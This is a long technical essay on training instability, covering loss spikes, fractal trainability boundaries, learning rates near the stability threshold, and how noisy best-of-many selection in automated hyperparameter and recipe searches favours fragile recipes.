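Bad data alone does not seem to explain loss spikes. Engineers training PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, saw roughly 20 spikes, according to *COPUS*, and dealt with them by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batches involved. Chen and colleagues note that the spikes did not return when the engineers replayed the same batches from a different checkpoint.

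The K2 runs also suggest that the data alone doesn't explain the spikes. The 7B and 32B models saw identical batches at every step, but the 7B model had 509 spike episodes and the 32B model had 105. The 7B model's learning rate was twice as high, which may partly explain the difference.

One incident in the 375B run suggests that loss spikes depend partly on the state of the weights and optimizer. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Five of the first six attempts to get that far failed. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but it got stuck again near step 200,520. There, training restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times before going back further, to step 200,000, got it through.

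Adam's lag would fit that account, since a checkpoint saved just before a spike would already contain the shrunken average. But it probably isn't the full explanation either. The K2-Horizon models all used β₂ = 0.95, in line with the remedy Bai and colleagues recommend, and still spiked. Bai and colleagues' largest test model has about 1/2,000 as many parameters as the 375B model, and they expect the shape of the loss and Adam's lag to act together in large runs. They also argue against an older theory that spikes occur because the loss curves more steeply at lower values. Their one-weight example shows that a spike can occur when the curvature is constant, but it can't rule out that changing curvature plays a part in real networks.

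Farid leaves open whether a spike in a large run is a crossing of the stability threshold or an escape, in which noise from random batches throws the weights out of one valley and into another. In Farid's own two-parameter model, a spike is like a ball thrown out of a valley that has become too sharply curved. The model is exact for two parameters but untested at scale. The cause of a spike matters for automated search because the remedies differ. Lowering β₂ helps when the cause is a lagging average, but not when it is the precision of the last layer.

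### The shape of the divergence boundary

Spikes show how a single run fails. Sohl-Dickstein's maps show where failure lies among recipes.

The images came from training a small network, with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units, on random data for 500 or sometimes 1,000 steps. The two axes were the learning rates of the input and output layers. Everything else stayed the same, including the initial weights. Each image covered a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 settings, or about 17 million training runs. A series of roughly 50 images zoomed in on the boundary by a factor of two each time.

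At every magnification there was more detail, with patches of success inside regions of failure and the other way round. The pattern continued over more than ten decades of scale, meaning that the finest structure was more than ten billion times smaller than the coarsest. It appeared in all six versions of the experiment:

- the baseline, with the smooth tanh function in the hidden units
- ReLU units in place of tanh
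- no nonlinear function at all
- random batches of 16 examples
- a single training example
- a map in which one axis was the average of the initial weights and the other a learning rate shared by both layers

A boundary like this is a fractal, and its dimension measures how jagged it is. Halving the size of the boxes used to cover a smooth line doubles the number needed. For a boundary of dimension D, halving the box size multiplies the number by 2^D, which reaches four when D is 2 and the boundary practically fills the plane.

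Some parts of the boundary are not fractal. If the input layer's learning rate is tiny, only the output layer learns, so the problem reduces to linear regression, whose behavior has an exact formula and no fractal detail. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand where to zoom, and says this biases the images.

Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the exercise with a two-layer transformer of 95,973 parameters, trained with Adam to predict characters in Shakespeare. The axes were the learning rate of the attention layers and the learning rate of everything else. The map has a stable region surrounded by a chaotic border, with dimensions between about 1.54 and 1.98. This supports the original finding in a more realistic network, but the boundary is defined somewhat differently. Torkamandi counted a run as converged only if its loss dropped below a fixed fraction of its starting value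 and stayed steady, so some "failures" are runs that learned too little. If the final loss varies erratically from one setting to the next, any such cutoff will produce a ragged line, and pure noise would give a dimension near 2. The highest values are therefore weak evidence about where training diverges.

### How little it takes

A neural network isn't necessary for any of this. In *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (Liu, 2024), the loss is a parabola with a ripple on it:

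loss = x² + ε · cos(2πx/λ)

Here ε is the height of the ripple and λ its wavelength. Liu ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent from x = 1, with learning rates between 0 and 1.5. The boundary between bounded and diverging runs was fractal once the ripple made the loss curve downward in places, which happens when ε/λ² exceeds 1/(2π²), or about 0.05. The boundary is fractal because a slightly different learning rate moves x to a slightly different spot, where the slope may be very different, and the two runs soon follow very different paths.

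In the same example, all the fractal detail in the boundary lies at learning rates (η) of 1 or more, where the parabola alone would be unstable. At each step, the parabola multiplies x by 1 − 2η, and the ripple can push x only a limited distance. When η is below 1, the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so x stays bounded however rough the ripple is. But x may still bounce around for the whole run, so a bounded run hasn't necessarily trained well.

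Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved more precise results for the task of finding two numbers u and v whose product is a given target. For almost every starting point, there is one critical learning rate below which gradient descent finds a solution and above which it fails. For a target of 1 and a start at u = 3, v = 1, their formula gives a critical rate of 0.44, well above the local stability threshold of 0.175 at that starting point.

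Without a penalty on large weights, the boundary between successful and unsuccessful starting points is smooth in this problem. Even so, an arbitrarily small change to a starting point right beside the boundary can send the run to a completely different solution, including one with much greater sharpness. Adding the penalty makes the boundary fractal, with an estimated dimension of 1.249. Liang and Montúfar contrast this chaos near the critical rate with the stable behavior at smaller rates.

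### What this means for a search

A winning trial provides very little information when the search stops right beside a jagged boundary. Nearby recipes may fail in no discernible pattern, so neither testing a few of them nor specifying the learning rate to more decimal places establishes which others are safe. A tuner that follows the slope of the score has a further problem, because near the boundary the slope at one setting is almost useless for predicting the score a short distance away. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that this is one reason meta-training is so difficult.

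None of this applies to a recipe well inside the stable region. Sohl-Dickstein found the fractal structure only at the boundary. Fractal detail at ever smaller scales doesn't show how wide the jagged zone is, and these maps don't establish its width for a large language model. If the zone begins 5% below the learning rate at which failure is certain, a recipe that can withstand a doubling of its learning rate is well outside it.

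The maps also hold the seed fixed, but in practice it varies. A different seed probably moves the fine detail, so someone who trains with many seeds would see the share of failed runs rise with the learning rate, rather than a fractal. That share is much easier to measure than the exact shape of the boundary, and more useful for choosing a recipe.

The boundary also depends on how long the run lasts. Sohl-Dickstein's runs ended after at most 1,000 steps, but instability can take most of a long run to appear. A stability margin measured on short runs may therefore be wider than that of the full-length run.

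## Why the best-scoring learning rates lie close to the threshold

Selecting recipes by score pushes a search toward instability only if recipes close to instability score better. A short calculation shows why they do on a quadratic loss.

Suppose the curvatures run from 1 in the flattest direction to 100 in the steepest, so that the local stability threshold is 2/100 = 0.02. At each step, gradient descent multiplies the error in a direction of curvature a by 1 − ηa. At η = 0.01 the flattest direction loses only 1% of its error per step, and the obvious way to speed it up is to raise η. But as η nears 0.02, the steepest direction overshoots so far at each step that it becomes slow too. The best constant rate is the one at which these two directions shrink equally fast:

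best rate = 2 / (smallest curvature + largest curvature) = 2/101 ≈ 0.0198

This learning rate is 99% of the threshold. Both errors then shrink by about 2% per step, and after 346 steps both are below a thousandth of their starting size.

Now raise the top curvature by 2%, to 102, as a different dataset or seed might. The multiplier in the steepest direction becomes −1.02, and over the same 346 steps the error there grows almost 900-fold. A lower rate prevents this but takes longer:

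| Learning rate | Share of threshold | Steps to cut every error 1,000-fold | Top curvature at the stability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0198 | 99% | 346 | 101 |
| 0.018 | 90% | 381 | 111 |
| 0.015 | 75% | 458 | 133 |
| 0.0099 | 50% | 695 | 202 |

Halving the learning rate lets the top curvature double before training becomes unstable, but it also doubles the number of steps. Setting the rate at 90% of the threshold is a better compromise, since the run takes only 10% longer and can withstand an 11% rise in curvature. A search scored on speed alone would still choose 0.0198.

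The best rate is closer to the threshold when the curvatures are more uneven. If the largest curvature is 10 times the smallest, the best rate is 91% of the threshold, and if it is 1,000 times the smallest, the best rate is 99.9%. Curvatures in networks are very uneven. Cai and colleagues note that most studies of the Hessian find a bulk of curvatures together with a few far larger ones. In a real network, self-correction would usually bring a raised curvature back down, so the danger is smaller than in the quadratic. The quadratic still explains why faster training and a smaller margin tend to go together.

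### Crossing the threshold on purpose

A schedule can beat every constant rate by temporarily exceeding the threshold. On the same quadratic, suppose a schedule takes seven steps at 0.03, which is 50% above the threshold, and then three at 0.01. In the steepest direction, the error doubles at each of the first seven steps, reaching 128 times its starting size. The first step at 0.01 then removes it completely, because 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0. In the flattest direction, the error falls to 78% of its starting size over the ten steps, compared with 82% at the best constant rate.

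This schedule also tolerates the rise in top curvature that ruined the constant rate. With a top curvature of 102, each of the last three steps still shrinks the error by a factor of 50. So a recipe can exceed the threshold and be less fragile than one that stays just below it, provided the rate comes down in time. The 128-fold increase in the error is harmless only because the loss is exactly quadratic. In a network, it could move the weights to a quite different region.

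Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, found schedules of this kind by brute-force search. They split each schedule into a shape and a base learning rate that scales it. They drew the shapes from eight families. Seven begin with a warm-up, then hold the rate constant or lower it along one of several decay curves, some fixed and some adjustable. The eighth, called "smooth non-monotonic", has seven free parameters and need not warm up or decay.

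The researchers first studied linear regression on synthetic data, trained for 1,000 steps with batches of 32. The loss is quadratic, and for large problems a formula gives the average final loss under any schedule. This let them compute the best schedule directly, by gradient descent on all 1,000 learning rates. The best schedule has no warm-up, keeps the learning rate high for most of the run and drops it sharply at the end.

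Many of the best schedules from the random search made the loss rise before it fell. Naganuma and colleagues take this as a sign that these schedules temporarily used rates above the largest constant rate that converges. They explain that the high rate speeds up progress in the flat directions and the decay at the end reduces the error in the steep ones, which matches the ten-step example.

The direct calculation is itself a small outer loop. Its best schedules were often close to ones that made training diverge, and a diverged run gave the outer loop no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore multiplied all the learning rates by 0.3 whenever the final loss exceeded 10, then continued the search. The schedule settled after about 300 outer steps. This is direct evidence that good scores can lead an outer loop to the divergence boundary, although linear regression tolerates large learning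 rates least, since its curvature cannot fall in response to the oscillations.

The theoretical optimum did better than all the winners of the random search when the researchers reran those winners with 1,000 seeds. The original search had tried 3,600 shapes per family with only 100 seeds each, and its winners had seemed to beat the optimum, which should have been impossible. The researchers suspect this happened because they had picked the best of thousands of noisy scores, and because the final loss on this problem has a log-normal distribution, in which a few runs end far worse than the rest.

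Small language models can also gain from a learning rate that looks too high at the time. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of each update across directions. The researchers doubled or halved the learning rate partway through training models with 22 million and 130 million parameters. The next step would raise the loss at the doubled rate and lower it at the halved rate. Yet in both models, the run with the doubled rate finished with the lower validation loss, once the schedule had brought the rate down.

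### Eleven million small networks

Naganuma and colleagues then ran the search on two networks, both trained with AdamW. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps and a transformer with 8 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for 1,600 steps. They sampled about 3,600 shapes per family for CIFAR-10 and 600 for WikiText-103. They tested each shape at 16 base learning rates, each at least a third higher than the one before, with 10 seeds on CIFAR-10 and 5 on WikiText-103. This took more than ten million runs on CIFAR-10 and more than one million on WikiText-103. They then retested the most promising shapes, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for WikiText-103, with 100 seeds.

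The base learning rate mattered far more than the shape of the schedule, as long as the schedule had both a warm-up and a decay. The best schedules warmed up for 10% to 30% of the run and then decayed, even in the family of schedules that requires neither. Flexible shapes also improved on the standard cosine decay, lowering the median training error on CIFAR-10 from 9.2% to about 6.4% and the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on WikiText-103 from 27.2 to about 26.7.

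Each schedule's score was the median, over seeds, of the lowest training loss that each run reached at any step. The researchers chose the median to avoid schedules that suit only one starting point, and it does that. But it doesn't reflect occasional failures, because as long as fewer than half the seeds fail, the median still comes from a run that succeeded. A run that becomes unstable late is also still scored on the low loss it reached earlier. On WikiText-103, some runs with near-optimal schedules did become unstable and ended with very high perplexity, but the paper doesn't give the proportion.

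However, in both networks the optimum was some distance below the threshold. Unlike in linear regression, a considerable range of learning rates above the optimum still trained without diverging. The choice of score also partly explains why searches favor rates near the threshold. When the researchers selected CIFAR-10 schedules by test error rather than training error, the best schedules had lower base learning rates.

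### Moving the threshold under a tuned schedule

The best evidence on fragility in this study comes from an experiment with a different purpose. To find out whether the best shape depends on AdamW's other settings, the researchers tuned a schedule at one value of β₁, the momentum setting, and then ran it unchanged at other values. But β₁ also moves Adam's local stability threshold. By the formula for Adam given earlier, going from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the threshold by more than half at the same learning rate, and going to 0.95 doubles it. These are the results for the schedules tuned at 0.9, with the reported standard deviation for WikiText-103:

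| β₁ during the run | Local threshold | CIFAR-10 training error | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18/η | 6.8% | 37.58 ± 1.91 |
| 0.9 | 38/η | 6.7% | 27.01 ± 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 78/η | 8.3% | 27.11 ± 0.02 |
| 0.975 | 158/η | 11.6% | 30.97 ± 0.06 |

Halving the threshold did no harm on CIFAR-10 but ruined the result on WikiText-103. Doubling it on WikiText-103 barely worsened the result and reduced the spread from 0.92 to 0.02. Low momentum alone doesn't explain the damage, since a schedule tuned at momentum 0.8 reached 28.8 on that dataset. The search seems to have put the language model's schedule close to the threshold and the image classifier's schedule well away from it. This is an inference from the table that Naganuma and colleagues don't draw. Lower momentum also averages out less of the noise from random batches, which could account for some of the damage.

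Their test of β₂, which sets how slowly Adam's average of squared gradients updates, shows even more clearly that reliability can worsen greatly while median quality barely changes. A WikiText-103 schedule tuned and run at β₂ = 0.9 had a median perplexity of 26.23, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The same schedule run at 0.9995 had a median of 26.77 and a standard deviation of 11.37. A tuner comparing medians would see only a 2% difference, although the standard deviation was more than 500 times larger. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that a slow average allows more loss spikes.

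Tuned schedules can also be fragile for reasons largely unrelated to the threshold. The best WikiText-103 schedule for training without weight decay gave a perplexity of 26.75. With a weight decay of just 0.001, the same schedule gave 29.2, whereas one tuned for that weight decay gave 27.05. Stronger weight decay favours keeping the learning rate high for longer.

For one family of schedules on CIFAR-10, even 100 seeds did not reliably identify the best ones. The researchers scored the schedules with two independent sets of 100 seeds and treated the first set's top 100 schedules as the reference. Rankings from the second set missed 41 of these schedules with one seed, 25 with ten seeds, and 17 with all 100. Many of the top schedules are therefore too close to rank, so a search could choose a steadier one over the nominal winner with no measurable loss.

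### Short budgets make caution expensive

Naganuma and colleagues deliberately stopped training early. They point out that with enough steps, most reasonable schedules reach a similar loss, and the differences they wanted to study disappear.

The quadratic shows the same thing. After 346 steps, the run at the best rate has 0.1% of its slowest-shrinking error left, while the run at half that rate has 3.2%. After 1,400 steps both have less than a millionth left, so no realistic score would distinguish them. An outer loop therefore strongly favors the rate with almost no margin when it scores recipes on short runs, but barely favors it when the runs are long. The exception is a budget of only a few steps, when most of the loss still comes from the steep directions, which a moderate rate damps faster.

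Xie, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization Hyper-parameter Laws for Large Language Models*, report a similar pattern in language models. They fitted a formula that predicts the final loss from the learning-rate schedule, the model size and the amount of data. They then used it to compare peak learning rates and warm-up lengths for a small mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, at four budgets between 3 billion and 30 billion tokens. The formula predicted that as the budget grew, the region of good settings would grow and the length of warm-up would matter less. Its error on runs that converged was below 0.5%.

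Training for longer does not necessarily change the best learning rate. When Naganuma and colleagues lengthened the WikiText-103 runs, the best base learning rate was always one of two neighbouring grid values, with no clear trend. More steps seem to narrow the performance gap between a lower rate and the best one without making the lower rate best.

### How far language-model optima lie from failure

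The cleanest measurement comes from a paper on another subject. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *A Refresh Interval Does Not Fully Specify a Refresh Schedule*, studied Mousse, a variant of Muon that also uses estimates of curvature but updates part of them only occasionally. Along the way they swept the learning rate at several model sizes with three seeds per setting. They called a run unstable if its final loss was more than 0.15 above the best. From the ratios they report, one can work out how far the lowest unstable rate was above the best rate:

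| Parameters | Best rate | Lowest unstable rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.0123 | 0.0368 | 3.0 |
| 350 million | 0.0110 | 0.0286 | 2.6 |
| 929 million | 0.0104 | 0.0245 | 2.4 |

A factor of 2.4 is a comfortable margin compared with the 1% in the quadratic, but it does not guarantee stability. In another experiment with the 350-million-parameter model, two of six runs were already unstable at 0.024, about 2.2 times the best rate. These runs used the same number of curvature updates but spaced them unevenly. The data also mattered, since runs on a corpus of books exceeded the instability limit at the same rate.

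Sweeps with more ordinary training show a similar pattern. *Depth Memory* (2026) compares several transformer designs, including a standard one with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The standard design's loss was 2.2496 at the best of three peak learning rates, 0.001. Halving the rate raised the loss by 0.006, and doubling it raised the loss by 0.014 without causing divergence. For comparison, the paper's new design lowered the loss by 0.036 at the same rate. A developer could therefore halve the learning rate and accept a loss increase about a sixth the size of the new design's improvement.

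Smaller reductions in the learning rate barely raise the loss, because near the bottom of a smooth curve the loss rises with the square of the distance from the optimum. A parabola through those three losses suggests that a rate 10% below the optimum would raise the loss by only about 0.0002, while Wang and colleagues put the variation between seeds in their own experiments at about 0.002. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) measured the effect on its own sweeps, where curves fitted to only three learning rates misjudged the best rate by 4% to 8% but the best loss by no more than 0.14%.

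Runs with learning rates between the optimum and the divergence threshold therefore finish with a worse loss, as Cai and colleagues' runs did at a peak rate of 0.04. This range provides a useful warning in an ordinary learning-rate search, because the average score begins to fall well before most runs fail. In the quadratic, the best rate is only 1% below the threshold, so the warning comes far too late.

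### Whether the gap shrinks as models grow

In Wang and colleagues' sweeps, the ratio of the unstable learning rate to the best one falls from 3.0 to 2.4 as the model grows about sevenfold. This is weak evidence that larger models are more fragile at their best settings. Neighbouring learning rates were 35% apart, so the position of each unstable rate is uncertain by more than the whole change in the ratio. The larger models also trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, because every run lasted 591 steps. Even if the decline is real, at this pace the best rate would not meet the unstable one until the model had over a trillion parameters, and three data points are too few to extrapolate that far.

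Many other reports that larger models are less stable compare models at the same learning rate, rather than at the same distance from each model's optimal rate. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that every unstable run was at the highest rate in its sweep and that larger models became unstable first. But larger models also had lower optimal rates, so the highest rate was further above their optimum. In the *Depth Memory* sweeps, doubling the rate from 0.001 to 0.002 raised the loss by 0.014 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.002 for a 400-million-parameter model. Parabolas through the losses have nearly the same curvature for both models, but the optimum is about 0.0013 for the smaller model and about 0.0009 for the larger one. The larger model's loss therefore rises more because 0.002 is further above its optimum.

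The best learning rate also depends on how long the model trains. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) fits it with a power law in model size and the amount of data. Testing whether the gap between the best learning rate and the threshold shrinks therefore requires measuring both at each scale.

Xie and colleagues fitted a rule for the boundary itself, using mixture-of-experts models of several sizes trained on 10 billion or 30 billion tokens. It starts from a critical learning rate that falls with model size and rises with the length of the run. The peak may exceed this critical rate, but only by a limited amount:

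largest safe peak / critical rate − 1 = constant × √(warm-up steps / total steps)

Under this rule, if a warm-up of 4% of the run lets the peak exceed the critical rate by 50%, a warm-up of 1% allows only 25%. A recipe's stability margin can therefore shrink with scale or with a shorter warm-up while its learning rate stays the same. The rule identified diverging runs on the researchers' grid with an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms. The researchers needed a separate rule because they fitted their loss formula only to runs that had converged. A search that relied on such a formula alone would have no information about failed runs.

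Theory gives a reason to expect the best learning rate to stay close to the stability threshold as networks get wider. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) considers networks with standard initial weights and a single learning rate for all layers. According to earlier theory, the largest stable rate for these networks must fall in proportion to 1/width. But at such rates the hidden layers of a very wide network barely change, so the network learns little about the structure of its data. In practice the best rate often falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√width, so quadrupling the width cuts it by about half rather than to a quarter.

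Haas and colleagues trace the difference to the loss function. With squared error, the gradient at the output is the output minus the target, so a growing output produces a growing gradient, and training with plain gradient descent diverges. Classifiers and language models usually use the cross-entropy loss, for which the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, and this can't exceed 1 in size however large the logits become. The logits can therefore keep growing with width while the rest of the network stays stable, as long as the learning rate is below a limit that falls as 1/√width. As the network widens, the hidden layers all keep learning at full strength only at this limit. Speed is therefore not the only reason the best rates lie near the limit, because a lower rate can also change what a wide network learns.

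The researchers tested this on simple networks up to 16,384 units wide and on GPT-style models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The best rates were often close to the largest stable ones, and the two moved together. When the researchers removed the trainable parameters from the normalization layers of a transformer trained with Adam, both rates began to fall faster with width. If the two always scaled alike, their ratio would stay about the same at every size. The one exception was in image classifiers with separate learning rates for different layers, where the best rate fell with width but the largest stable rate did not change, so the gap widened.

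Haas and colleagues assume that the arithmetic is precise enough to handle the growing logits. The late failures that Chen and colleagues reported came from this kind of growth in a 16-bit format, so the usable range of learning rates in a low-precision run may be smaller than the theory allows.

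## How picking the best of many noisy trials favours risky recipes

On the quadratic in the previous section, a search favors learning rates near the threshold because they train faster. But a search can also pick a risky recipe when the risk brings no benefit, because it keeps whichever recipe scored best, and a score based on a few runs depends partly on luck.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a search tries 100 equally good recipes, and each score differs from the recipe's true quality by a normally distributed error. The best of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, although the recipe behind it is no better than the rest. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures for shorter lists, where the winner's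 score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three equal options and 1.54 with ten.

The winner's score is at least as high as the score of the truly best option. The best option's score equals its true quality on average, and the winner's true quality can't be higher than that. So on average, the winner's score is at least as high as its true quality.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options really differ. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If neighbors are one standard deviation apart, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 on average, and the search picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the excess is only 0.07 and the search picks the best option 98% of the time. The curse is therefore strongest late in a search,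 when the remaining improvements are small compared with the noise.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search for reward signals that help software agents learn. With three seeds per task, the best candidate from an evolutionary method called CMA-ES scored 0.707, against 0.610 for the best from random search. On ten fresh seeds per task, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower, with the best at 0.596, while all three random-search finalists scored higher, with the best at 0.632. Picking the best of many noisy scores can explain the falls but not the rises, so the change of seeds may also have played a part.

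### When some recipes are noisier than others

If every score is equally noisy, the winning recipe's score overstates its quality, but that recipe is still the best choice on the evidence. Selection favors risky recipes only when some recipes have noisier scores than others.

Suppose all 100 recipes have the same average quality, but the error has a standard deviation of 1 for half of them and 2 for the other half. The noisier half then produces the winner about 99% of the time. Even if the noisier recipes were worse by 2 on average, one of them would still win more than half the time.

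*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. When errors are normally distributed but larger for some kinds of candidate than others, the winner's expected quality approaches that of the noisiest kind as one tries more candidates, even if that kind is worse than a random pick. This happens because very high scores depend more on the size of the error than on the average. Suppose steady recipes average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and erratic ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A steady recipe must land five standard deviations above its average to score above 6, which happens once in 3.5 million trials. An erratic recipe needs only three, which happens once in about 740.

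Gui and colleagues studied how to choose among a language model's answers, not among training recipes. In simulations where the worst candidates had the noisiest scores, trying more candidates eventually made the choice worse in four of six settings. On real sets of answers, this happened rarely and only in code generation.

Unstable recipes have noisier scores, but the noise is skewed toward bad results. In *Straight to Zero*, the spiking runs ended with a higher loss than the others. The fifty training runs in *PolyPythias*, with models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, were highly consistent apart from a few outliers. Instability seems to produce occasional very bad runs rather than unusually good ones, so the normal distribution is a poor model for it. The greater danger for a search is therefore that its few trials include none of the very bad runs, not that one trial gets lucky.

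### A recipe that fails one time in ten

Recipe A always reaches a loss of 3.00. Recipe B reaches 2.97 in 90% of runs and diverges in the rest. Which one a search picks depends on how it combines the runs:

| How the search scores each recipe | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|
| One run | 90% |
| Median of five runs | 99% |
| Mean of five runs, with a failed run scored as 10 | 59% |
| Mean of 29 runs, with a failed run scored as 10 | 5% |

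Scoring each recipe by the median of five seeds, instead of by a single seed, makes the search more likely to pick B. B's median is a failed run only if at least three of the five runs fail, which happens less than 1% of the time, and adding more seeds reduces that chance further. The median scores that Naganuma and colleagues used have this weakness.

The mean does better because it counts the failures. If a failed run scores 10, roughly the loss of an untrained language model, B's true average is 3.67, well above A's 3.00. But five runs of B will all be healthy 59% of the time, and the search then picks B. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The score given to failed runs also determines how often a recipe can fail and still have the better average. At a score of 10, B's failure rate would have to be below about 0.4%.

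Recipe B resembles the BF16 recipe that failed for about 10% of seeds in the GPT-2 runs by Lee and colleagues. They suspect the true rate is higher, since they stopped every run early. A BF16 run took about four hours, and a run in the more precise TF32 format, which had no failures, took about eight. A search that ranked recipes by speed would choose BF16. For these short runs that would be the right choice, because BF16 needs only about 4.4 hours per success even when failed runs are repeated.

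Preferring the risky recipe is therefore sometimes reasonable. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classes picking the best of several seeds as safe when the aim is to choose a final model. Someone who keeps the weights from a good run of B has a model with a loss of 2.97. B's failure rate then matters only to people who rerun the recipe, particularly on a model too expensive to train twice.

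Poli and Yilmaz (2026), in *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy*, go further and argue for searches that deliberately take such gambles. They compare two imaginary algorithms with the same average accuracy. One succeeds in half its runs and does terribly in the rest, while the other gives the same inadequate result every time. With restarts allowed, only the erratic one ever solves the problem. If a single run succeeds with probability P, the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

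runs = log(0.01) / log(1 − P)

This gives about seven runs for the erratic algorithm and two for B. Poli and Yilmaz searched for the settings that needed the fewest total gradient steps, including restarts, on eleven kinds of model and five classification datasets. The best settings consistently had unusually large learning rates. For accuracy targets near a model's limit, many short runs took the fewest total steps. Most of the models were small and trained with full-batch gradient descent, so a failed run used little compute.

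### Small risks that add up

B's failure rate is high enough for a careful researcher to notice. A search that makes many small changes can reach a similar rate by adding risks that are each too small to notice.

Suppose a search accepts twenty changes to a recipe, and each adds an independent 1% chance that a run fails. A run of the final recipe has a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of avoiding all twenty failures, so it fails 18% of the time. Testing each change with one run does almost nothing to prevent this, because the added risk makes a change only 1% less likely to pass its trial.

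A search can accept changes that don't help. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate that a one-seed check would count about one in seven useless changes as an improvement. The estimate is based on 693 runs of unchanged code from a benchmark for fast training. At that rate, a search would accept twenty useless changes after trying about 140 of them. This would take less than twelve hours at five minutes per trial, as in the paper's small language-model experiments.

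This calculation assumes that changes tend to add risk rather than remove it. That is plausible early in the search, since a recipe that almost never fails can hardly become more reliable. Later, the search may also accept changes that make training safer, such as qk-layernorm, and the risk could level off or fall.

The risks may not be independent either. If every change causes failures on the same seeds, the total stays near 1%. If the changes all use up the same stability margin, the first ten may cause no failures and the eleventh may cause many. Some changes carry much more than a 1% risk. Zhang and colleagues found that making models deeper had a large effect on how often they diverged on noisy data, while making them wider had little effect. Their 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of its training data was random tokens.

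The calculation also assumes that the search never retests an accepted recipe. If it instead reran the current best recipe with a new seed after every accepted change, the chance of at least one failed rerun would exceed 50% by the twelfth change and reach 88% by the twentieth. Rerunning stops the accumulation only if the search acts on the failure, for example by going back to an earlier recipe.

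Failed candidates provide some of the same information without extra compute. Every candidate inherits the risk of the recipe it modifies, so once that recipe fails 18% of the time, about 18% of harmless changes will appear to break training. A search that discards failed candidates loses this evidence, but plotting the share of failed trials over time would show the increase.

### Whether to re-test the current best

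Re-testing also guards against ordinary lucky scores. Suppose a change lowers the true score by one standard deviation of the measurement error. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that a search that accepts any positive measured gain without re-testing will accept this change 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages about half a standard deviation.

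Hu and Tang ran loops in which language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements. With 16 test questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Training recipes may behave differently, but many recipe searches use the same selection rule.

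A lucky score can also keep the current best recipe in place, because later candidates have to beat a number that is too high. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in". They found signs of it in changes accepted later, which overstated their gains less than a model without lock-in predicted. Lock-in would slow the accumulation of bad changes but also block some good ones.

Researchers who study evolutionary search disagree about whether to re-test solutions. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) recommends re-testing the current best solution in every round, because the search may otherwise get stuck on one that got a single lucky score. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that re-testing makes the search perform much worse on some simple problems. An unlucky re-test can lead the search to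 replace a good solution with a worse one. This objection is weaker when the search is testing whether a recipe is fragile, because a diverged run is a real failure of the recipe, and bad luck can't cause one in a recipe that never diverges.

Repeating runs for only the leading recipes takes less compute than repeating them for every recipe. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) tested this with SMAC, a widely used tuner. Versions that ran every setting on a fixed set of 10 or 100 seeds were slower than a version that used a single seed, but their results held up better on new seeds. The standard version, which runs the best settings on more seeds, was fast and its results held up best.

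A rule designed to guard against lucky scores can still miss rare failures. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes a team of AI research agents, calls the promotion of changes that only seem to help "champion pollution". Its system immediately accepts a change if the gain exceeds two standard deviations of the noise, and requires a second seed if the gain is smaller. If healthy runs have a standard deviation of about 0.002, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, B's advantage of 0.03 over A is 15 standard deviations, and the system would accept B after a single healthy run.

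### How often tuning makes results worse

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how much damage noisy selection does in ordinary tuning. At each point in a search, the current best configuration is the one with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the amount by which its test error exceeds the lowest test error of any configuration that has held that position. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement in test error that the search had made over its starting point:

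relative overtuning = (final test error − lowest test error along the way) / (initial test error − lowest test error along the way)

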